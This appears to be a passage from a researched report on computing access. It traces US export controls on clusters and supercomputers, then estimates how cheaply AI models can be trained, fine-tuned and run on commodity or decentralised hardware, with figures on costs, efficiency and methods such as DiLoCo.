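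The limit of 85,000 MTOPS, announced less than a month after GAO's report, was the first to exceed GAO's figure for clusters. But cluster builders were also buying faster parts. The Space Simulator of 2002 had a combined peak of almost 1.5 teraFLOP/s, which by the same rough conversion was nearly eight times the limit of 190,000 MTOPS adopted earlier that year. To keep up, officials would have had to estimate cluster performance every year or so, and critics of Livermore's idea doubted that anyone could do this consistently.

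GAO wanted a panel of experts to examine all these options. The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted GAO's findings but rejected the panel, saying they were already studying the question. When GAO asked for documents to support that claim, neither department supplied any.

President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computers, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. Two outside reviews that year also recommended abandoning MTOPS. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect standard was better than none, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions. By then the controls probably cost American companies little. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that licence applications to sell computer equipment, technology and software to China totalled $35 million in fiscal year 2004, while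 computer exports to China were worth $780 million.

### What the computing was worth to a weapons programme

A weapons programme that built a fast cluster would still have to run it, and the Los Alamos officials stressed that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A busy computer centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data between the computer, its disks and long-term storage. Supercomputer vendors sold software that automated this work, which staff otherwise had to do by hand.

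Avalon's owners spent less than ten hours a week on maintenance, but they were experts who had built the machine largely for their own programs. A weapons laboratory with many users would have needed more help. Livermore thought this might be much less of a problem for India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

Experts disagreed about how many military programs would suit a cluster. Livermore saw little difficulty in programming one, because the system software was the same as on most commercial parallel computers and universities worldwide taught the methods. Other specialists told GAO that some problems could not be split into parallel parts, and that battlefield systems might need results faster than a cluster could produce them. Defense Department officials were most concerned about traditional vector supercomputers. The industry sold about 300 of these a year, and export controls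 on them could still have worked if important military programs needed them.

The Space Simulator cluster ran one tightly coupled test at about half the speed of a specialised supercomputer with as many processors, which suggests that clusters could run many of the same programs but took longer. That delay was often acceptable in weapons design, but not in defending a ship against missiles, where the crew needed an answer during the attack.

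Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case. An Energy Department assessment completed in June 1998 found, according to GAO's summary, that the value of fast computers depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good data from real nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing. Russia had so much test experience that computers would add less, though they could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. A country building its first, simple bomb could manage with PCs.

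India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Energy Department thought they might now be able to make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. But the Stanford study had concluded that speeds in this range were already uncontrollable in 1995. If both assessments were right, export controls could not keep India and Pakistan from getting the computers that could help them.

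For other military uses, the evidence is much weaker. GAO's *Export Controls*, a companion to its 1998 report, found that the government had worked out how particular countries might use fast computers, and at what speeds, only for nuclear weapons. The 1995 study was supposed to assess the other uses, but its principal author told GAO that the necessary data did not exist. In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify uses that strongly satisfied all three of their premises.

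The president's report of August 2000 had to justify the new limit to Congress, but it did not assess what would follow if Russia or China could run the 22 military programs it mentioned. It said that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such work and were unlikely to make good use of the computers. The 1998 study had listed 172 military programs that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 run on computers between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one. That list shows which computers people had used, but slower ones might have been sufficient.

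In September 1998, GAO recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern were using fast computers, and at what speeds. The department had not done so by December 2000. Congress had meanwhile ordered an annual report on the military effects of technology exports, but the report only had to cover licensed exports, and the parts of a cluster didn't need a licence.

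## Training AI models on commodity hardware

Training an AI model is a large parallel computation, much like the simulations that Beowulf clusters ran. By 2013, researchers were training large neural networks on clusters of gaming graphics cards. What a small group can train this way depends on how much computation it can pay for and how much data its chips have to exchange.

### One training step

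A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. When training begins, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

Each training step starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. The backward pass then goes through the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate the gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Finally, software called the optimiser moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The next step needs the new parameters, so the steps have to run one after another, like the time steps of a gravity simulation.

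A simple rule estimates the total work, or training compute:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it calculates gradients for the intermediate results as well as for the parameters. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of each text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use.

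The free program nanochat, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025, trains small chatbots from scratch. Its project page describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The run lasted about 33 hours on eight Nvidia H100s. At their peak speed of 990 teraFLOP/s each, the chips could have done 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. The run therefore reached about 46% of peak, compared with 12% for the gravity code on Avalon. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do efficiently.

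### Three ways to divide a model

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then combine their gradients with an all-reduce, so that every copy gets the same update. The nanochat model's gradient is 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In an efficient all-reduce among eight chips, each chip sends seven eighths of that amount to compute the totals and the same amount again to distribute them, for a total of 6.7 gigabytes.

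Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across chips, so each chip does part of the arithmetic for every token. The chips have to add up their partial results, an operation called an all-reduce, about twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass. A model with 32 layers therefore needs about 128 all-reduces per step.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few complete layers of the model. Each chip passes its results to the next, and the gradients come back in the reverse order. This requires little communication, but later chips wait for the first results and early chips wait for the gradients. Programmers reduce the waiting by splitting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. With eight chips and 32 pieces, each chip is still idle about 18% of the time.

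The table applies each method to the nanochat model on eight chips, assuming that each step covers 524,288 tokens and each layer passes on 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. At that batch size, the real run took about 72,500 steps of 1.6 seconds each.

| | Data | Tensor | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip holds | The whole model | A slice of every layer | Four whole layers |
| Each chip sends per step | 6.7 GB | 481 GB | 4.3 GB |
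| Time over NVLink (450 GB/s) | 0.01 s | 1.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Time through a PC slot (64 GB/s) | 0.1 s | 7.5 s | 0.07 s |
| Time over gigabit Ethernet | 53 s | 64 min | 34 s |

With data parallelism over gigabit Ethernet, each step would take about 55 seconds instead of 1.6, and the 33-hour run would last about 46 days. The chips can send some of the data while they compute, but they can't hide 53 seconds of communication behind 1.6 seconds of work. Bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges. Beyond a certain size, though, extra text in a batch barely improves the gradient. (Methods for training over the internet cut the number or size of the exchanges instead.)

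Data parallelism requires the whole model to fit on each chip, which limits its use on a cheap cluster. In a common set-up, training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. At that rate, the nanochat model needs about 30 gigabytes. A GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card has 32, which leaves very little for intermediate results.

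At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 70 billion parameters would take 1,120 gigabytes, the entire memory of 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s. Its developers would have to divide the model among chips, usually keeping the tensor-parallel parts inside a single server or rack, where the links are fastest. They can also spread the 16 bytes per parameter across the data-parallel chips. This saves memory but increases traffic between chips, which is slow on gaming cards because they lack NVLink.

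### The graphics-card cluster of 2013

In 2012, researchers at Google trained a neural network with over a billion parameters on unlabelled images from YouTube, and parts of the network learned to respond to faces and cats. Google's system, DistBelief, used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines and took a few days. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on three servers with graphics cards. COTS stands for "commodity off-the-shelf". Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both systems, and another member of the 2013 team came from Nvidia.

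The full cluster had sixteen servers, each with two ordinary processors and four GTX 680 gaming cards. Each card had 4 gigabytes of memory and ran at about one teraFLOP/s. An InfiniBand network connected the servers at 56 gigabits a second, and a free MPI library moved data directly between cards in different servers.

The team said it had not used Ethernet because copying gradients between machines would have taken too long. A network with 250 million parameters takes up one gigabyte. A card could calculate its gradient in milliseconds per image, but copying that gradient to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds. InfiniBand at full speed can copy it in about a seventh of a second.

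Larger networks wouldn't fit on one card, so the team divided each image into regions and assigned each region, along with the parts of the network that processed it, to a card. Because each artificial neuron took input from only a small patch of the image, a card already had most of the data it needed. It fetched the rest mainly from cards handling neighbouring regions, much as nodes did in the Los Alamos gravity code.

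With all 64 cards, the cluster could train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. Each update used 96 images and took less than 0.6 seconds, so a pass through all 10 million images took about 17 hours. The program made two passes for each of the network's two main stages. Extra cards sped up training for large networks but made little difference for small ones. The software also took a lot of work. The team's first code for the main calculation ran at 300 gigaFLOP/s on cards capable of over 1,000, and a rewrite brought the most important operations up to between 700 and 885.

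The bigger network performed slightly worse. Its best neuron for recognising faces was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in a network of 1.8 billion parameters. Its best neuron for cats scored 69.4%, compared with 73.0% in the smaller network and 64.7% for guessing. Coates and colleagues thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Cheap hardware had let them train a larger network before anyone knew how to use the extra size well.

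Their paper doesn't give a price. The Register, citing *Wired*, reported that the cheap system cost about $20,000 and Google's cost $1 million. It applied the $20,000 to the sixteen-server cluster, but that cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost almost $32,000 at their launch price of $499. The figure makes more sense for the three-server system.

On those figures the saving was fiftyfold, far more than the three- to fivefold saving typical of Beowulfs. But the two comparisons are quite different, because Loki's processors did roughly the same job as those in commercial machines, while the 2013 cluster replaced ordinary processors with graphics cards, which are much better at this kind of arithmetic. Google could also use its thousand machines for other work.

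This cluster was not a Beowulf by the strict rules of 1997. Its graphics cards were mass-market products, but its InfiniBand network was not, and the team wrote the code for the cards in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming language. The parts needed to copy the cluster were easy to buy, but most of the team's code would not have run on another company's cards.

### What a small budget can train now

Nanochat is a useful guide to current costs because its developers publish the code, hardware and running times. Willison (2025) gives a rental price of about $24 an hour for a server with eight H100s. The costs of the second and fourth runs below are based on the same price. Such runs are usually compared with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019.

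| Run, on eight rented H100s | Hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, October 2025 | 4 | $100 | Can hold a simple conversation |
| Longer run, October 2025 | 12 | $290 | Slightly better than GPT-2 |
| 1.9 billion parameters | 33 | $800 | Better than GPT-2, but makes many mistakes |
| Speed record attempt, January 2026 | 3 | $73 | About as good as GPT-2 |

Better software cut the time needed to match GPT-2 on this hardware from about 12 hours to 3 in under four months. Nanochat was new in October and probably had some easy improvements left to make, so this pace is unlikely to last.

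A rented server of H100s is cheap, but it is hardly commodity hardware. A gaming card at home would be slower. The January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to nanochat's log of such attempts. An RTX 5090 at half its peak speed would need just under five days for that much computation. The $800 run would take the same card about seven weeks, if the owner could make it fit in memory.

One person with one gaming card can therefore train a model like GPT-2, but not one like GPT-4. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes GPT-4 as the first model whose training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would take the same card about 3,000 years. Renting H100s for it would cost around $18 million at nanochat's cost per operation, assuming that thousands of chips worked together as efficiently as eight. These figures cover a single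 successful run and leave out failed experiments, data collection and the salaries of people who know how to train such a model.

Some important models need far less training compute than general chatbots. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, at only 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a quarter of what the $800 nanochat run used. Reproducing AlphaFold takes expert knowledge of biology and machine learning, but its final training run was within a hobbyist's budget. A small cluster is therefore much more useful for training specialised models like this one than for training general chatbots.

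### Fine-tuning and running a downloaded model

The nanochat runs are examples of pretraining, which builds a model from random parameters. Someone who wants a capable model on a small budget would usually do better to download one that a company has already pretrained and use it as it is or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small amount of new text, for example to teach the model a subject or a style of answering.

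Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 more than 200 years at half its peak speed. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the card could finish in about an hour and a quarter. Updating all 8 billion parameters would still need 128 gigabytes of memory, but a popular method, LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a much smaller set of added ones.

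Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions made a model called s1-32B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on a thousand worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, or about $21 at nanochat's rental price. In data collected by Epoch AI, the original model scores 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and s1-32B scores 59.6%. Part of the gain came from making the model work longer on each answer. A Google model wrote the solutions, so the $21 run depended on two models that large companies had already paid to train.

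Running a model needs much less memory than training it. The computer doesn't have to store gradients or the optimiser's data, and it can compress each parameter to about half a byte. Epoch estimates that an RTX 5090 can run a model with up to 40 billion parameters. Training usually needs 16 bytes per parameter, so the same card has room for two billion at most.

Epoch compared the best downloadable models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind, up to August 2025. The downloadable models were behind by six to twelve months on average, depending on the test. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

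These results apply only to running finished models. LG's EXAONE fits on a gaming card, but that doesn't mean anyone could have trained it on one. Epoch also warns that developers may be more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use is probably somewhat longer. Epoch's limit of 40 billion parameters is based on a fairly short conversation of about 8,000 tokens. The card also has to store data about the text so far, which at 20,000 tokens leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

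### How fast training gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls for two reasons, whose effects multiply. A dollar buys more computing each year, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result.

If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, costs fall tenfold in about 7.3 years (ln 10 / ln 1.37). If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined gain is about 4.1 times a year (1.37 × 3), and costs fall tenfold in about 1.6 years, mostly because of the assumed gain in algorithms.

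The hardware rate of 1.37 is slightly cautious. Epoch AI now estimates that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. It compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with the recent GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much but is roughly 200 times as fast. As a rough check, consider GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, using 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Pilz and colleagues estimate that this cost at least $4.6 million. At nanochat's cost per operation, the same computation would have cost about $580,000 by late 2025. The cost therefore fell by a factor of eight in a little over five years, or nearly 1.5 per year.

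Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a threefold improvement a year, approximately, but it uses the prices companies charge for running models, which may not follow training costs closely. Epoch AI uses test scores and the training compute of leading models to estimate that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a slower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed halves every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year.

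The table combines these estimates and adds three recorded price falls. Pilz and colleagues report two of them. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, and in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price. The third is the fall from the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 to $73 for nanochat.

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | Years for a tenfold fall |
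|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, 1.37 a year | 1.37-fold | 7.3 |
| Hardware only, Epoch's current rate | 1.49-fold | 5.8 |
| Hardware 1.37, algorithms 3 | 4.1-fold | 1.6 |
| Hardware 1.49, algorithms 3 | 4.5-fold | 1.5 |
| Hardware 1.49, algorithms 6 | 8.9-fold | 1.1 |
| Image classifier, 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold | 1.7 |
| GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2-fold | 2.0 |
| GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |

Training costs fell more slowly in all three recorded cases than in the combined estimates, although the image classifier comes close. The GPT-2 case covers the longest period and shows the slowest fall. If hardware improved by 1.49 times a year, algorithms contributed only about 1.7 times a year. That may be too low for modern models, since GPT-2 was small and some newer methods probably help more at larger sizes. A tenfold fall in cost every one and a half to two and a half years seems reasonable, and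 Epoch's sixfold rate would shorten that time.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of falling costs. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more people can do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps large developers as well as small ones. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data needed for training.

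The relationship between spending and performance can be written as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the money a developer spends, fₕ gives the number of operations that money buys, and fₐ gives the performance of a model trained with that many operations. Better chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ for everyone, so any developer can reach the same performance for less money or higher performance for the same money.

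Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train, roughly the reported cost of GPT-4. A large developer can spend $100 million on each model, a smaller company $1 million and an individual $10,000. If costs fall 4.1-fold a year, the company can afford the capability after 3.3 years and the individual after 6.5. By the time the company can afford it, however, the large developer's $100 million achieves what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the company still has a hundredth of the large developer's effective computing.

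The waiting times depend heavily on the rate. At the GPT-2 rate of 2.5-fold a year, the company waits five years and the individual ten. At 8.9-fold a year, the company waits about two years and the individual about four.

The example keeps budgets constant, but large developers have been spending more each year. If the leader doubled its budget annually, it would have almost a thousand times as much effective computing as the company after 3.3 years, up from a hundred times. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much faster than performance per dollar, so buyers as a group must be spending far more.

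Smaller developers may also miss some algorithmic gains. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and training methods in 2019, but released almost no details of GPT-4's in 2023. Without new algorithms, a company would wait about 12 years for cheaper hardware to cut its training costs a hundredfold, at the current rate estimated by Epoch. That is an extreme case, because researchers change jobs, discover similar methods independently and still publish a good deal.

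Each further increase in computing tends to improve a model less, so a hundredfold advantage doesn't make a model a hundred times better. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so richer developers had almost nothing left to gain, and everyone else caught up. But in a contest such as financial trading, a trader with a slightly better model may win most of the money. The access effect matters most where a fixed level of performance is enough to do something valuable or dangerous, whatever the leaders can do by then.

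People can also get a capability without training a model themselves. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone whose computers have enough memory can run it immediately, and the developer can't take it back. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model for cybersecurity work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The company with $1 million in the example would have had to wait years to train an equivalent model.

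## Training one model across distant machines

Volunteers lent their computers to science over the internet long before anyone trained an AI model that way. In 1999 the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home, which searched radio telescope recordings for signs of other civilisations. Its server cut the recordings into pieces of about 340 kilobytes. A volunteer's PC downloaded one piece in about a minute by modem, spent hours analysing it and sent back a short list of anything unusual. The PCs never had to contact each other, so slow connections hardly mattered.

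Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, had a harder problem to divide, because the time steps of a simulation must be computed in order. Its scientists gave volunteers many separate short simulations and used statistics to put the results together. At its peak the project ran at 2.43 exaFLOP/s, more than all the TOP500 machines of the time combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

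Ordinary AI training doesn't divide this way, because every step ends with an all-reduce of the whole gradient. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one all-reduce for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. Training it takes about 235,000 steps, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years.

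The machines can avoid most of this delay by exchanging updates less often and sending less each time. This low-communication training can help both a company that splits a run between its own sites (distributed training) and a group that pools machines from many owners (decentralised training). Epoch AI calls both "decentralised", but the two differ greatly in how much computing they can gather.

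### Exchanging updates less often

In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simplest form of gradient-based training), several sites start with identical copies of the model, and each trains on its own data for a number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their parameters and continue from the average.

The copies drift apart between averages because each site trains on different data. If they drift too far, the average can be worse than any single copy. In 2018 Sebastian Stich proved that, for a class of simple problems, local SGD needs about as many gradient calculations as a method that exchanges data at every step, provided the gaps between averages are not too long. Neural networks fall outside that class, so researchers had to test by experiment whether local SGD worked on them.

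Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known version for language models, DiLoCo, in 2023. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, using an ordinary optimiser. Site m ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences with an all-reduce to get Δ.
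5. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All the sites start the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Local SGD would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's second optimiser also has momentum, so it adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it ends up below 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

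Epoch AI reports that the machines could run 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts total traffic 500-fold. The largest model tested this way had 400 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the $800 nanochat model.

DiLoCo still sends the whole update at once, so a site's connection is idle for most of the round and then overloaded while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and 24 steps per round, for example, it sends one fragment at each step. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later, which does little harm if the delay is short. Streaming DiLoCo also shrinks each number it sends to four bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold.

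### Compressing what the sites send

A site can send less data by using fewer bits for each number, which is called quantisation, or by sending only the largest changes, which is called sparsification. Both lose information, so many methods add error feedback, in which each site records what it left out and adds it to its next update. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

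SparseLoCo, a method from 2025, combines all three with DiLoCo's long rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Covenant-72B* to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, which is 146 times as much, or 73 times as much at the 16 bits per number common in AI training.

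At two bytes per parameter, an update for a model of this size is 144 gigabytes, which takes 3.2 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. In the Covenant run, each participant did 30 training steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend training if they had to wait for each update to be sent.

| | Computing between exchanges | Time to send one update | Share of time spent computing |
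|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 40 s | 3.2 hours | 0.3% |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 20 min | 3.2 hours | 9% |
| Every step, compressed | 40 s | 2.6 min | 20% |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 20 min | 2.6 min | 88% |

Together, the two methods cut the traffic about 2,200-fold, though neither is enough on its own. If the chips also kept training while they sent the data, as in Streaming DiLoCo, they could avoid the remaining 2.6-minute wait.

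The table doesn't include download time. In the Covenant run, each participant also downloaded updates from up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes per round. That would take 50 minutes at 100 megabits a second, so a home connection of this speed would still have been far too slow.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because the downloads alone would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. They would be consistent if the limits were in megabytes a second, in which case the participants had much faster connections than most homes.

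### Coping with slow and broken machines

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, the sites still have to finish each round together, so one slow or broken site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously without waiting for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, combines their changes and sends back the result. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last exchange. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from another learner and resumes training.

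The syncer can proceed with a single learner, but it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. In a test with eight learners on two types of Google chip, the slowest learners were at least 18% slower than the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 54.4% on a set of language tests. When it took whichever learner was ready, the chips were always busy but the score fell to 51.4%. With the brief wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score rose to 55.3%.

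The Decoupled DiLoCo paper also simulated failures, assuming that each chip breaks down once a year. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data-parallel training that could continue on the remaining chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight decoupled learners. The researchers had only about a thousand real chips, so nobody has yet shown that the system works on a million. They did train real models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, which did about as well on tests as models from ordinary training.

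The same design lets an owner add spare chips for part of a run. In one experiment, quadrupling the number of learners for half of the computation cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data parallelism, without noticeably affecting quality.

### The main decentralised runs

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers trained a small model together on consumer hardware. The run took 22 days and would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2017. Several companies have since organised much larger runs. Training compute in the table is estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

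| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

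Covenant-72B appears to be the largest published decentralised pretraining run. It used about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 exceeded. The same compute on rented H100s would cost about $900,000 at nanochat's cost per operation.

Its participants were not hobbyists, since a server with eight B200 chips, the successors to the H100, costs several hundred thousand dollars. The internet replaced the expensive network between servers, but the chips inside each server still used Nvidia's fast links.

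Lidin and colleagues tested several finished models in the same way. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. ARC-Challenge uses school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model | Where it was trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
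| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, did worse than Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B on all three tests, though it also had less training compute. It used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and 8-bit numbers. Its chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then waited for the exchange, which took about eight minutes with 14 servers. Consilience, from Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU despite having almost five times the training compute of INTELLECT-1. The tested version came from the first run of an unfinished project, and its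 developers used a different method and different data, so the result is weak evidence about DiLoCo.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence so far that a decentralised run can produce a respectable model. It scored slightly higher than both of the data-centre models on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag. The comparison isn't controlled. Covenant-72B's training text may have been better than that of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and its last stage of pretraining included instructions, code and mathematics. After fine-tuning for conversation, it solved 63.9% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version. Still, any harm from the slow connections was small enough for differences in data to hide it. Leading models of 2026 are far better than any in the table.

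Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. With open participation, some people might submit bad work. SETI@home could check for this by sending the same piece to two volunteers and comparing the answers. The Covenant run instead used a program called Gauntlet, which tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one improved the model's predictions. An update should help most with the text that its sender was supposed to train on. If it helped more with other text, the sender lost points, because they had probably copied someone else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted about 17. Participants who did useful work earned rewards through a blockchain, so they were more like contractors than volunteers.

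### Using gaming cards

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Training an 8.6-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 138 gigabytes, over four times the memory of an RTX 5090. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis-8B was trained with pipeline parallelism instead, with the model split into seven stages of roughly 20 gigabytes each. Many machines held copies of the same stage. Separate programs sent each batch through one machine per stage, favouring fast machines and skipping any that had failed.

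Machines in a pipeline have to pass on intermediate results for every batch, so they can't simply exchange data less often. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these results took about a hundredth of the usual space. Machines holding the same stage of the model also occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters in the background.

The run lasted 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a group of H100s in one place. In tests with a smaller model, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

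This is much closer to a Beowulf than Covenant-72B is, but the network was slow. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which about 19 H100s could match at nanochat's efficiency. Renting enough H100 time for the whole run would have cost around $48,000. The network was also partly under central control. Pluralis, the company that organised it, ran some of the machines and a server that controlled who could join and which stage they would hold.

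Home computers are better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Each machine can generate attempts independently, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the work resembles volunteer computing. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this method to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, it coordinated more than 800 nodes, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

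### What happens with more sites

In 2025 Zachary Charles and colleagues studied how DiLoCo's results change with the size of the model and the number of sites. Compared with ordinary training, DiLoCo did better as models grew and worse as the number of sites increased. Epoch AI calculates from their results that using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

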